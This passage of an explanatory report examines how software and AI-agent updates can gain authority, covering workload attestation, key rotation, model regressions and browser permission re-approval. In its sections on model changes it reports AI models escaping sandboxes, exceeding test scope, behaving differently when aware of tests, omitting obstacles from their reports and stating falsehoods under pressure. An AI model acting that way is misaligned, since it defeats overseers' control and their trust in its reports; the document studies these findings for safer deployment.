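Microsoft had said in its general guidance that BitLocker users did not need to take any action for Microsoft's own updates. A later update stopped the prompts by not installing the new start-up program on PCs with the incompatible policy. Those PCs could start normally, but they did not get the newer Secure Boot protections until an administrator removed the policy or suspended BitLocker for the change.

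### Credentials for a verified program

On servers, the equivalent of sealing is workload identity, in which a program receives a credential only after another system has checked what it is. The firm then doesn't need to store the program's password in a file.

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes one such system. An administrator first registers the properties that a program must have. On each server, a helper program proves to a central service which machine it is running on. When the invoice agent requests a credential, the helper uses the operating system to identify the requesting process, looks up its properties and compares them with the registered ones. If they match, the agent receives its credential.

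The result depends on which properties the administrator chose to check, which can include the user account, the program's location on disk, or its service account in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. Version 2 would normally match on all of these, so the check would show where the agent runs and under which account, but not which version it is.

To check the version, the system must inspect the container image, a package holding the program and the files it needs. Image tags can be moved, as Trivy's version tags were, so SPIRL's *Docker Workload Attestor* recommends identifying the image by its hash in policies that need a fixed image. The attestor can also require a signature from the company's release process. Teleport's *Sigstore Workload Attestation* describes a similar check. Before issuing a credential, Teleport finds the signatures for the exact image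 that is running and tests them against the customer's policy.

In the cloud, the firm could apply this to the payment key by storing it encrypted and letting AWS's key service decrypt it only for an approved enclave. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* describes two main ways to recognise an approved enclave, by a hash of its image or by the certificate used to sign the image. AWS recommends combining the certificate with the role assigned to the server, because that policy keeps working when the image changes. But if the vendor holds the signing key, version 2 gets the payment key without any decision by the firm.

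The firm could hold the signing key itself. In a tutorial from Google, one bank owns customer data and another writes a program to analyse it. The bank that owns the data inspects each new version and signs its image, and Google's service then issues an access token only to a program with that signature. If the bank listed approved hashes instead, it would have to edit its access policy at every release. Google argues that switching from hashes to signatures doesn't weaken security. That seems right for admitting new versions, provided that the bank inspects them and guards its signing key. Withdrawing approval is harder with signatures, because the bank can delete a faulty image's hash from a list, but a signature stays valid unless the policy has some other way to reject the image.

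With this arrangement, version 2 of the invoice agent would have started that November night without a payment key. The thirty-one invoices would have waited until the finance manager examined and signed the new image. The manager might still have missed a fault, especially one in an AI model or instructions stored outside the image, but version 2 would not have received the key automatically.

### Changing the key and the code together

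Sometimes a firm wants to replace the key as well as the program. The safe method is to let the old and new keys overlap:

1. The bank issues a second payment key with the same limits and goes on accepting the first.
2. The administrator gives the new key to version 2 and keeps the old one available for version 1.
3. Version 2 begins paying with the new key.
4. The administrator confirms from the bank's logs that payments use the new key and that nothing still depends on the old one. A report that runs only at month end is easy to miss.
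5. Once the firm no longer expects to return to version 1, the bank revokes the old key.

Suppose the bank instead revokes the old key on the first morning. Two days later, somebody notices that version 2 misreads German invoices, and the administrator restores version 1 with its old settings. Version 1 reads the invoices correctly again, but it presents the revoked key, so the payment service refuses every request. Keeping the key in a vault, outside the backup, would let version 1 pick up the new key, as long as it can handle the new key's format.

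If each version has its own key, the bank can also see from its logs which version made each payment, and it can revoke version 2's key without stopping version 1. But while both keys work, a thief has two keys to steal instead of one, so the overlap shouldn't last longer than the firm needs.

On 21 March 2025, the internet company Cloudflare caused an outage while replacing the credentials that the front end of its storage service, R2, used to reach stored data. *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) reports that engineers created new credentials at 19:49 UTC and kept the old ones working during the changeover. They installed the new credentials at 20:19 but left out a setting that named the production system, so the credentials went to a different copy of the program. Believing the change was complete, they deleted the old credentials, which the production system was still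 using, at 20:37.

The deletion took time to spread through the storage system, so failures began to show only after an hour, at 21:38. The engineers first suspected that the new credentials were spreading too slowly, so they created another set and, at 22:30, installed it in the same wrong place. They found the mistake six minutes later in the production system's release history and restored service at 22:45. Over those 67 minutes, every write to R2 failed, as did about 35% of reads.

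Cloudflare's written procedure was to delete the old credentials before checking the logs to validate the change. Engineers must now first confirm from the storage system's logs that the new credential is in use. Cloudflare also moved the work to a release tool that enforces the choice of system, and wrote down its informal rule that at least two people check the change.

The overlap method also works for lists of approved programs. Containment Chamber's *Enclave Operations*, a manual for software that runs in AWS enclaves, has administrators accept both the old and new image hashes, install the new image everywhere, and only then remove the old hash. Removing it earlier would cut off any machine still running the old image.

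### When the key has leaked

Letting updates change secrets is risky. An update that can replace the payment key can install the wrong one, and a vendor that ships keys inside its updates has a copy of every customer's key. A rule that forbids updates from containing or choosing secrets addresses both risks and, unlike the freeze rule, still allows emergency revocation. After a leak, the vendor's update could also make the agent fetch a replacement key that the bank issued directly to the firm.

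After a confirmed leak, the bank should revoke the old key before the new one is in place, even though the agent will stop, because an overlap would let the thief keep using the old key for as long as the bank accepts it. For the invoice firm this is an easy decision, because a thief could empty the account, while a night without payments would annoy suppliers. If version 2 leaked the key, the firm must also stop version 2 before it issues another, or the new key will leak the same way.

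When attackers got into Cloudflare's Salesforce system through Drift, a connected outside service, Cloudflare disabled Drift and immediately disconnected all other third-party services from Salesforce. It then issued new secrets for all of them and began replacing those secrets every week. Frequent replacement limits how long an unnoticed theft remains useful, and it gives staff practice before an emergency. Many organisations seem to lack that practice. According to NHI Mgmt Group's guide, 71% of machine accounts and similar identities miss the recommended replacement schedule.

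The credential that creates new payment keys needs stricter protection than the keys. If the agent could use that credential, a compromised version of the agent could replace each key as soon as the bank revoked it. Zhou sorts credentials into four levels of sensitivity and allows only people to use those in the highest, which would be a sensible level for the credential that creates keys.

Deciding how soon to revoke a credential is harder when a leak is possible but unconfirmed and many people depend on the credential. After the axios attack, OpenAI left more than five weeks before the block on Mac apps signed with its old certificate. An immediate block would have stopped people from installing genuine copies or opening them for the first time. If OpenAI had found evidence of theft, such a long delay would have been much harder to defend.

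## Same permissions, different behaviour: replacing an AI model

A gateway can keep the payment key away from version 2, but the AI model inside version 2 still decides which payments to request. Suppose the vendor's update replaces only that model and leaves the code, instructions, tools, permissions, keys and €500 limit unchanged. A vendor might do this to get a faster or cheaper model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's November models cost less than the previous versions and produce text up to 30% faster. The vendor could reasonably treat the switch as maintenance, and most checks on permissions, signatures and secrets would allow it.

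### Competence, affordance and authority

Zhang and Zhang distinguish competence, affordance and authority. A new model directly changes competence, or what the agent can work out from a bill, but leaves authority unchanged, or what the mail system and the payment service allow.

Affordance, the set of actions that the agent's software lets the model express, also stays the same on paper, but a better model can use actions that the old one never managed. Suppose the software has always offered a mailbox search with a complicated query format. Version 1's model kept getting the format wrong, so it opened the Invoices folder instead. Version 2's model writes correct queries and searches all 20,000 messages. Version 1 stayed in the folder partly because of its inability to search, which nobody had recorded as a safeguard.

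The three terms describe what an agent is able to do and what it is permitted to do, but not what it tends to do. When a bill has no matching purchase order, one model might stop and ask, while an equally competent one might look for a similar order and pay. Zhang and Zhang address this elsewhere in their framework by classing a model switch as a change of "control state", because it replaces whatever selects actions, interprets the user's wishes and handles failures. Their usual response is to measure the agent again and keep the old grant only if it covers that kind of change.

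An agent can act in ways far removed from the purpose of its permissions. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The test ran without the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models, so the rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. But the internet access the testers granted allowed the model to do much more than the task required.

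### Tasks that go from right to wrong

A newer model usually makes fewer mistakes overall, but it can still fail at particular tasks that the old one handled correctly. Researchers call each such case a sample-level regression, or a negative flip. Suppose version 1 handles 92% of invoices correctly and version 2 handles 95%, but 2% of invoices go from right to wrong. Over 10,000 invoices, the results would be:

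| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 right | 9,000 | 200 | 9,200 |
| Version 1 wrong | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

Errors per 10,000 invoices fall from 800 to 500, but 200 of the 500 are new. If the vendor publishes only the average accuracy, 92% before and 95% after, the firm can't tell how many failures are new, because the number could be anything from 0 to 500. At thirty-one invoices a night, 200 new failures per 10,000 means about four a week.

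Those four may do more harm than the errors that version 2 fixed. The bookkeeper has learned that version 1 makes mistakes on handwritten bills and checks them, but nobody yet knows which bills version 2 tends to get wrong. The errors may also differ in cost. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose comparing deployed AI systems by multiplying the probability of each kind of failure by the damage it does and adding up the results. Suppose all 800 of version 1's errors were good bills wrongly held back, each costing €5 of staff time, for a total of €4,000. If version 2 makes 300 errors of that kind and sends 200 payments to the wrong account, at an average loss of €150, its errors cost €31,500, nearly eight times as much, even though accuracy has improved by three points. Abbas and colleagues exclude harms that have no defensible price, such as disclosing sensitive personal data,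 from this sum and cap their probability instead.

Real updates produce regressions too. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, published in August, compared five pairs of successive models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on six standard tests. They added the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a special case, because the newer model was so much stronger. Each model answered every question once, with random variation switched off. A selection of their results shows how little the change in average accuracy says about regressions:

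| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School maths (GSM8K) | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Harder maths (MATH) | +23.6 points | 228 of 1,139 (20.0%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Harder maths (MATH) | +1.8 points | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |
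| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | Programming (HumanEval) | +18.3 points | 17 of 67 (25.4%) |

The largest percentages come from tests on which the old model was weak. Mistral v0.2 solved only 449 of up to 5,000 harder maths problems, so many of those successes may have been fragile. Some right answers on a multiple-choice test are also lucky guesses. On the school maths test, Qwen2.5 solved about 91% of the problems, and about 2% of the whole set went from right to wrong. That result is close to the invoice example and is a better guide for a firm whose agent already does its job well.

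One of those problems concerned a teacher who gives five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, each with fifteen students who pay $15 each. The old model correctly calculated $7,425 for the week. The new one answered $2,925, the total for Saturday and only one weekday. An invoice agent that made this mistake with a weekly service contract would underpay the supplier, and the €500 limit would not prevent the underpayment.

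All nine models in the five main pairs are small (seven to nine billion parameters) and at least nineteen months old. Sheng and Lu did not test any with a separate reasoning phase. Current frontier models probably regress less often on school maths, but there is no obvious reason why harder work, such as long tasks with many steps, should be free of the problem.

### Predicting which tasks will fail

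Sheng and Lu mainly wanted to know whether a signal measured while the model is running could flag likely regressions. If so, the invoice agent could send flagged bills to a person or to the old model. They scored each signal by the probability that it ranks a random regression above a random task that didn't regress, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

On the larger multiple-choice test, the new model's own confidence scored well (0.82–0.85) among questions that the old model had answered correctly. But in real use nobody knows which questions those are, and across all questions the score fell to 0.59–0.63. For harder maths and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two models assigned to the same text helped more often. No signal was best for every task and update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

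Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the best of three trials, on Gemma's programming tasks, this repaired 5 of 17 regressions, for a net gain of about three tasks out of 164. In the other two, it repaired over a quarter of the regressions, but the old model got enough other tasks wrong to cancel the benefit. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a firm would probably do somewhat worse.

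The invoice firm may not be able to do this. The old model has to remain available, and most of the signals require access to a model's internal calculations, which companies that sell models over the internet generally don't provide. If it can't, the practical alternative is to run both versions on old invoices before the switch.

### Measuring how much has changed

Abbas and colleagues suggest a simple measure for such a comparison:

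D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request and g is the type of outcome a version chooses for it. For the invoice agent, the types could be "pay", "hold" and "ask the manager". D is the probability that the two versions choose different types of outcome. To estimate D, the firm could switch payments off and replay the 900 or so invoices from the manager's month-long trial. If version 2 chooses a different type of outcome for 27 of them, D is about 3%.

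Some of the 27 may be corrections, so a positive D isn't necessarily bad. The manager can use the measure to find which invoices to look at, and reading 27 is much less work than reading 900. It would catch the German bill for "1.200" euros, because version 1 reads the amount as €1,200 and asks for approval, whereas version 2 reads it as €1.20 and pays.

D does not detect a change in the content of an action if its type stays the same. Suppose a bill for €480 arrives in an email that gives a fraudster's account number. Version 1 pays the supplier's registered account and version 2 pays the one in the email. Both actions count as "pay", so this invoice adds nothing to D, although the firm has lost €480. Abbas and colleagues therefore advise using D together with a check of whether each result is correct. This check is easy for payments because a program can compare the amount, the payee and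 the account number with the records from the trial. For an agent that writes letters to suppliers, somebody has to decide what counts as correct.

Many models vary from one run to the next, so even comparing version 1 with itself might give a D above zero. The firm can measure this variation by replaying the invoices through version 1 twice. A small sample can also miss regressions. If 2% of tasks regress, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none (0.98^100), while a sample of 900 should contain about eighteen. Even 900 invoices can miss rare regressions, and if no German supplier sent a bill during the trial month, the sample doesn't test German number formats at all.

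### Formats, instructions and changes nobody announced

Agents also depend on the format of a model's answers, because a program has to read them. If the invoice agent's code requires an amount and an account number in a fixed layout, an introductory sentence can stop the payment even when the answer is correct.

In *Test Before You Deploy* (April 2026), Chishti, Oyinloye and Li looked for such problems in seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts about login functions, data checking and structured output, and ran each three to five times by hand through Claude's web page. The login and database functions mostly held up, but structured output varied more between models. Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra data, Sonnet 4.5 returned errors too early on some tasks, and Sonnet 4 wrote one program in JavaScript instead of Python. Some of the models belong to different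 size classes, so not every difference represents an update that a customer would receive.

Chishti and colleagues also found that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one for safe encoding the next, though the model's name had not changed. They suspect Anthropic silently changed the model. With so few runs, random variation could explain the result equally well, and the web page doesn't show the exact model version, which would settle the matter. The study is too small and too manual to show how often such changes happen. Its stronger evidence comes from a GPT-4 study it cites, in which the share of generated code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Extra text around otherwise correct code would count as a failure on this measure, but it would also break an agent that passes the answer straight to another program.

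A vendor that changes the model will often rewrite the instructions to suit it, which can cause regressions of its own. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, kept the model fixed and changed only the instructions. With the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, adding general rules to the user's prompt cut passes from 26 out of 30 to 9 on a test of answers with citations. Stricter instructions about the output format helped on a separate data extraction task. These are small tests on one computer, but a drop of 17 in 30 is too large to blame on chance. If the invoice agent's vendor changes both the model and the instructions, the firm can't tell which caused a new error unless somebody tests them separately.

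### What the developers found between versions

The developers of the largest models publish their own comparisons of successive versions, and some show very large changes in behaviour. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything outside it, and counted how often they used outside credentials or files. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures as 39% of scenarios for Mythos 5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. An agent switched from one model to the other could keep the same access but use it very differently.

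The newer model was also more capable. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and Kovacs (2026) notes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that it is better at finding security flaws. A loss of the ability to escape therefore can't explain the fall from 39% to 3.1%.

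The twelvefold fall in the sandbox figure might be partly due to the model recognising tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a separate audit in which Anthropic examined the model's internal activity. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the 3.1% figure understates the rate in real use. But test awareness rose by only eight percentage points, so it seems unlikely to account for most of the fall.

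OpenAI reports a similar improvement between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's test of very difficult or impossible tasks, run without the models' usual safeguards, Sol overstepped its set limits in 48% of cases and Astra in none. In simulated workplace tasks, OpenAI counted 89% fewer unintended outcomes with Astra than with Sol, such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely. But OpenAI says it is still investigating a trend in its results that could make it harder to supervise the model by reading its written reasoning.

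According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the next update, GPT-6.2 Astra, took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. An invoice agent with this fault might pay twenty-nine of thirty-one bills and report the job finished, without saying that it couldn't open two attachments. It would break no permission, and the firm would find out when a supplier complained. OpenAI greatly reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. Another company's agent on the same model would lack such instructions unless its vendor wrote them.

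Anthropic's models also improve in some areas and get worse in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in long conversations, the model handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but requests about surveillance and influence operations worse. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to state things it knew to be false. For a firm whose agent writes to suppliers about late payments, honesty matters more than how the model handles requests about biological weapons. An overall safety score would hide these differences, so the firm needs separate results for the kinds of conduct its grant of permissions depends on.

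### Whether greater ability needs a new approval

The argument for asking for permission again whenever a model becomes more able is that people grant permissions with an agent's weaknesses in mind, often without noticing. The administrator gave version 1 access to the whole mailbox and saw it open only one folder. Under the same written permission, a more able model can find password-reset messages in the mailbox, work out which supplier websites they belong to and use them to log in.

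Greater ability can also weaken the enforcement itself. Zhang and Zhang's guarantee of a fixed ceiling holds only if the agent can't tamper with the monitor, which is harder to ensure when a model is better at finding security flaws. Anthropic reports that during external testing, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. The company rates the incident as low in severity. Developers sometimes respond to ability alone. Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, because of Opus 5.5's capabilities.

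On the other hand, the firm is paying for better reading of invoices, which gives the agent no new authority. Zhang and Zhang explicitly don't ask for a new dialog after every model update, because for them the answer depends on the terms of the grant. If the manager approved the agent only with models from one developer, switching to another developer's model suspends the grant, even if the new model is no more able. An upgrade within the approved range leaves the grant in force. The evidence from Claude and GPT also counts against automatically requiring new approval. In the two largest changes, the more able model overstepped its limits far less, so a firm that waited for approval would have kept using the worse-behaved version.

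Requests would also be frequent. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within seven weeks of each other, and people who already approve 97% of an agent's permission prompts are unlikely to study a new one every few weeks. It is unclear how much more able a model would have to be to trigger a request. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data on each new model, then decides more or less by feel whether it has crossed a threshold, though most of the decisions turn out well. A series of small updates might never trigger a request, even though ten updates that each raised some score by 5% would raise it by 63% in all. Any comparison should therefore be with the model that the manager approved, not the previous one.

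A rule based on ability would also miss other changes in behaviour. OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, because it had made the model too flattering.

The arguments for seeking approval again are convincing for particular abilities but not for ability in general. A higher score in mathematics gives the manager no reason to reconsider the payment limit. Evidence that the new model can find stored passwords, escape its sandbox or persuade staff to approve a payment is different, because the original approval depended on the agent being unable to do these things. Firms should therefore always test a more able model, and require new approval if the tests find such an ability or worse conduct. Some firms may prefer to suspend an agent whenever its model changes, which is safer but stops the payments each time. In either case, the firm has to know that the model has changed, and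 a vendor that treats the switch as maintenance may not mention it.

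## Asking for approval again

Some updates need re-authorisation, for example because version 2 would send mail, or because tests show that its new model can find stored passwords. Somebody who is entitled to refuse has to review the change and decide whether to approve it. If they refuse, the program must lose some of its authority or at least gain none.

A notification is weaker than a request for approval, because the change takes effect unless the user acts to undo it. Logging in again is different because it only confirms who the user is. When the invoice agent's refresh token expires, the administrator may have to enter a password to reconnect the mailbox. Version 2 then keeps the same access without anyone having considered whether it should.

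A platform can also ask for approval at fixed intervals, even if nothing has changed. Apple did this for screen-recording apps in macOS Sequoia, the 2024 Mac operating system. According to MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Will Require Users to Update Screen Recording App Permissions Monthly* (2024), Apple replaced a weekly prompt with a monthly one before release and stopped asking after every restart. By October it was reducing the prompts again for apps that people use regularly, according to MacRumors' *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency* (2024). A fixed schedule doesn't track updates, so an app can change the day after its monthly approval, and one that never changes still triggers twelve prompts a year.

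### Off, old or limited

Suppose version 2 of the invoice agent fixes a fault that causes double payments and also requests permission to send mail. If the administrator is away for a week, what should run in the meantime?

If an update to a browser extension adds a permission that carries a warning, Chrome switches the extension off until the user accepts, according to Chrome's *Permission warning guidelines*. A developer surprised by this asked about it in the mailing-list thread *Chrome is disabling the extension after update* (Mishra, 2017). Devlin Cronin replied that switching extensions off stops them from silently increasing their permissions. If the invoice agent were switched off in the same way, suppliers would wait a week for their money.

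Mozilla considered the same design for Firefox in *Display permission prompt for webextensions background updates*, a task on its public bug tracker assigned to Swan. Markus Jaritz, who worked on the interface, wanted to switch extensions off. Jaritz argued that many users would otherwise stay on outdated versions or need repeated reminders, and that users probably wouldn't miss an extension they wouldn't click once to keep. Swan, who used extensions that block trackers and scripts, objected to Firefox turning off such protection without consent. Jaritz answered that users would see the notice as soon as Firefox started, before anything private happened. But Firefox reloads the previous session's tabs at startup, so pages would load without the blocker. Others agreed with Swan, and one called an old version the lesser of two evils.

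In Firefox, an update that needs additional permissions still installs only after the user approves them, and cancelling leaves the previous version running, according to *Requesting the right permissions*, Mozilla's guidance for developers on Extension Workshop. Under this approach, the invoice firm's payments would continue, including the double payments. Jaritz's worry was also justified, because a user who never wants to grant the new permission misses every later fix unless the developer drops the request.

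The remaining design installs the new version with only the old permissions. Cayosoft Guardian, which monitors and restores Microsoft directories, does this in one of its configurations. Cayosoft's *Troubleshooting missing Entra ID permissions after product update* describes a release that needed a new permission, ProfilePhoto.Read.All, in Microsoft's Entra ID. After the update, Guardian keeps working with its existing permissions, and a health check reports the missing one. An administrator then has to open the account's settings, click "Grant access", complete a consent wizard and run the health check again.

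Guardian needs this manual step because its service account is in read-only mode and can't renew its own permissions. Cayosoft's wording suggests that a more powerful account could renew them, so the program would be approving itself. The manual step also leaves all earlier permissions in place, so an account can end up with permissions that no current version needs.

| Until somebody answers | Security | Lost function | Fixes |
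|---|---|---|---|
| The program is off (Chrome) | Neither version can misuse the old grant, but any protection the program provided is gone | Everything | They wait, though the old faults do no harm meanwhile |
| The old version runs (Firefox) | Known faults stay open | New features only | They wait |
| The new version runs on the old permissions (Cayosoft) | New code uses the old grant straight away | Whatever depends on the missing permission | They arrive at once |

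The last design works best for the invoice agent. The firm gets the fix, suppliers get paid, and the reminders wait for the administrator's approval. Unexamined code can use the payment key, but that is also true of any update that asks for no new permissions. The vendor also has to write version 2 so that it still runs if the administrator refuses the extra permission. If it can't, keeping the old version is usually better than stopping the agent, unless the old version has a fault serious enough that the firm would have switched it off anyway.

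### When Chrome asks

Chrome doesn't simply compare two lists of permissions. Let G be everything the user has ever granted the extension and not revoked, and R everything the new version requires. Chrome works out the warning messages that go with each set, and switches the extension off if R produces a warning that G doesn't already cover. Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, written for developers of the open-source project behind Chrome, sets out what follows:

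- Some permissions, such as storing an extension's own data, carry no warning. Adding one changes nothing for the user.
- A broader permission covers a narrower one. An extension that can read the browsing history can add access to the most-visited sites, and one that can reach all of google.com can add maps.google.com.
- Adding an optional permission, which the extension asks for while it is running, never switches it off.
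- If an optional permission becomes a required one, the extension stays on for users who had already granted it and goes off for everyone else.
- If version 1 has a permission, version 2 drops it and version 3 brings it back, the extension stays on for people who installed version 1. It goes off for people who started with version 2.

These rules avoid many pointless prompts, but the last one has a drawback, because G never shrinks when a developer removes a permission. A user who saw version 2 drop access to their browsing history might reasonably think the access was gone permanently, but version 3 can restore it without a prompt, even if the extension has a new owner by then.

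When the browser decides whether to prompt by comparing warnings, a new permission that has no warning does not cause a prompt. Firefox has a similar list of silent permissions, which includes cookies and the ability to watch network requests, so an extension that can already reach every website can add both in an update without a prompt. Browser faults can also prevent the prompt. Launchpad's *CVE 2022-22754* records a flaw in Firefox before version 97 that let some extensions update themselves and skip the prompt for new permissions.

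Developers of Chrome extensions can get the Cayosoft design by using optional permissions. The update installs at once, and the extension asks for the extra permission when the user first tries the feature that needs it. Chrome and Mozilla both recommend this, but Firefox doesn't let extensions request some permissions this way, including those for managing downloads and privacy settings. Firefox also accepts such a request only in response to a user action, such as clicking a button, so an agent that works at night would have to wait until morning to ask.

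### What it costs to ask

One developer's account, *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, shows why suppliers dislike asking users for approval again. The extension synchronises online videos for people watching together. Its website needed to open two pop-up windows, but Chrome's pop-up blocker stopped one of them. The permission that solves this also covers websites' access to cookies, location, microphone and camera, and the warning listed all of those. Chrome switched the extension off for everyone and asked them to approve the new permission. Over the next few days the extension lost 50,000 users, compared with about 700 uninstalls on an average day. The developer made the permission optional again, but lost more users during the 12 hours Google took to review the change.

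The 50,000 refusals are less alarming than they look, because the developer thinks most of these people had stopped using the extension and remembered it only when the prompt appeared. This is the clear-out Jaritz wanted. The post doesn't give the total number of users, so the share lost is unknown. The developer also agrees that the complaints were justified, because the permission was broad enough to do harm. For some of the people who refused, then, the prompt worked as intended.

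Even so, a developer who has read that post will hesitate to ask for new permissions. In *Why Mozilla shouldn't copy Chrome's permission prompt for extensions* (2016), another extension developer had already complained that a significant share of users never re-enable a disabled extension. Developers are therefore tempted to request every permission in version 1, as many Android developers did when additions triggered a prompt. Requiring approval for every addition can thus lead to broader grants at the start.

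Repeated approval requests also reduce users' attention. Mozilla acknowledged in *Extensions in Firefox 77* (2020) that repeated prompts can overwhelm users. Research on browser warnings has found that the more often people see a warning, the less attention they give it, and people who use AI agents describe the same thing. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own care in such answers, so the share who read requests carefully is probably lower.

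The most detailed evidence comes from a survey published in November. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use AI coding agents how often they approve seven kinds of action without close review, from reading secrets to running destructive commands. The share who said they often do so ranged from 21% for secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet and outside tools. 64% said they often do so for at least one of the seven kinds. That figure sounds worse than it is, because each developer had seven chances to say yes.

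Among surveyed developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agent writes, 61% often approve at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The share was higher among people who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more, and the gap remained. Perhaps some people learned about an incident by approving the action that caused it. The sample isn't representative and the answers are self-reported, so the exact percentages matter less than the lack of any sign that awareness makes people read more closely.

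Some users turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about how agents handled files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the agent had acted with automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts a session.

However, one prompt per update is a very different burden from hundreds per session, and most of this research concerns requests that arrive while an agent works. Even Yan's experiment fitted a simulated day of eighteen actions into about fifteen minutes. People who click through dozens of prompts in a morning without reading them might still read one that arrives twice a month.

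### Twenty-three notices in 96 days

A small trial gives an idea of how often updates would raise the question of renewed approval. Akanji and colleagues ran their prototype for detecting silent permission gains on a Pixel 7 phone with 214 apps. It produced 23 notices in 96 days, about one every four days. The notices concerned only 13 apps, three of which have over a billion installations each. A typical notice read "This app has gained a new permission: Read Images. Review in Settings."

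To estimate the burden on other phones, the researchers assumed that every app gains one such permission a year. Someone with 80 apps would then get about 1.5 notices a week, and someone with 365 apps would get one a day. The estimate is probably too high for most people, because at that rate the trial phone should have produced about 56 notices, more than twice as many as it did.

So a platform can report these changes without overwhelming users. The trial doesn't show that people would read the reports. It covered one phone, and the researchers left how users understand the notices to later work. They point out that 23 notices are few beside the dozens of social-media alerts people get every day, but a notice among dozens of others is also easy to dismiss. The prototype announces changes that Android has already made, so it never had to pause an app to wait for an answer. A user who objects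 still has only Android's single switch for the whole permission group.

Together with the surveys, the trial suggests that fatigue is a good reason not to ask users about every action, but a weak reason not to ask them when an update adds new powers. It becomes a stronger reason if minor changes also trigger prompts. External tools for AI agents change so often that asking for approval whenever a tool's description is edited would soon resemble the coding agents' frequent prompts.

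### When the user can't judge the change

Even the few people who read permissions carefully may not know what they allow. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73% of practitioners believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour. In the interviews, where people had to explain their understanding, almost half described it as partial or absent. These were software professionals, who have more technical knowledge to draw on than the invoice firm's bookkeeper.

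Firefox lets companies force an extension onto employees' computers, and Mozilla developers agreed that such extensions should receive new permissions automatically when they update. It makes little sense to ask employees about a program they didn't choose and can't remove. The obvious person to ask is an administrator, but the administrator made the decision when the company first installed the extension and isn't necessarily asked again when it updates. Unless somebody at the company examines releases before they reach employees, the extension gains new permissions without anyone deciding that it should, as happens within Android's permission groups.

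A store can do some of the reviewing for people who have no administrator. The developer of the video extension also publishes it for Firefox, where it belongs to a programme of recommended extensions whose updates human reviewers check. A reviewer can read the code and ask why a video extension needs the microphone, much as a regulator does for a medical device, but can't know how much a particular user would mind granting that access.

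At the invoice firm, the IT administrator and the finance manager should both have a say. The IT administrator can find out whether permission to send mail covers every address or only suppliers, and the finance manager knows whether the firm wants its suppliers to get automatic reminders. The office manager, who holds the AI Administrator role, can click "approve" but may not know either of these things. If nobody with the relevant knowledge is available, the firm should refuse the new permissions for now, which does little harm as long as version 2 can run on its old ones.

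People seem able to state rough limits even when they can't assess a particular command. In the same survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent sensitive data and 56.1% would never give it full control of the machine, while 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. A platform could enforce such limits itself, without showing users the requests that break them. It is less certain that people would set these limits, since most of the rules Yan's participants wrote only postponed the decision.

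### What a request should show

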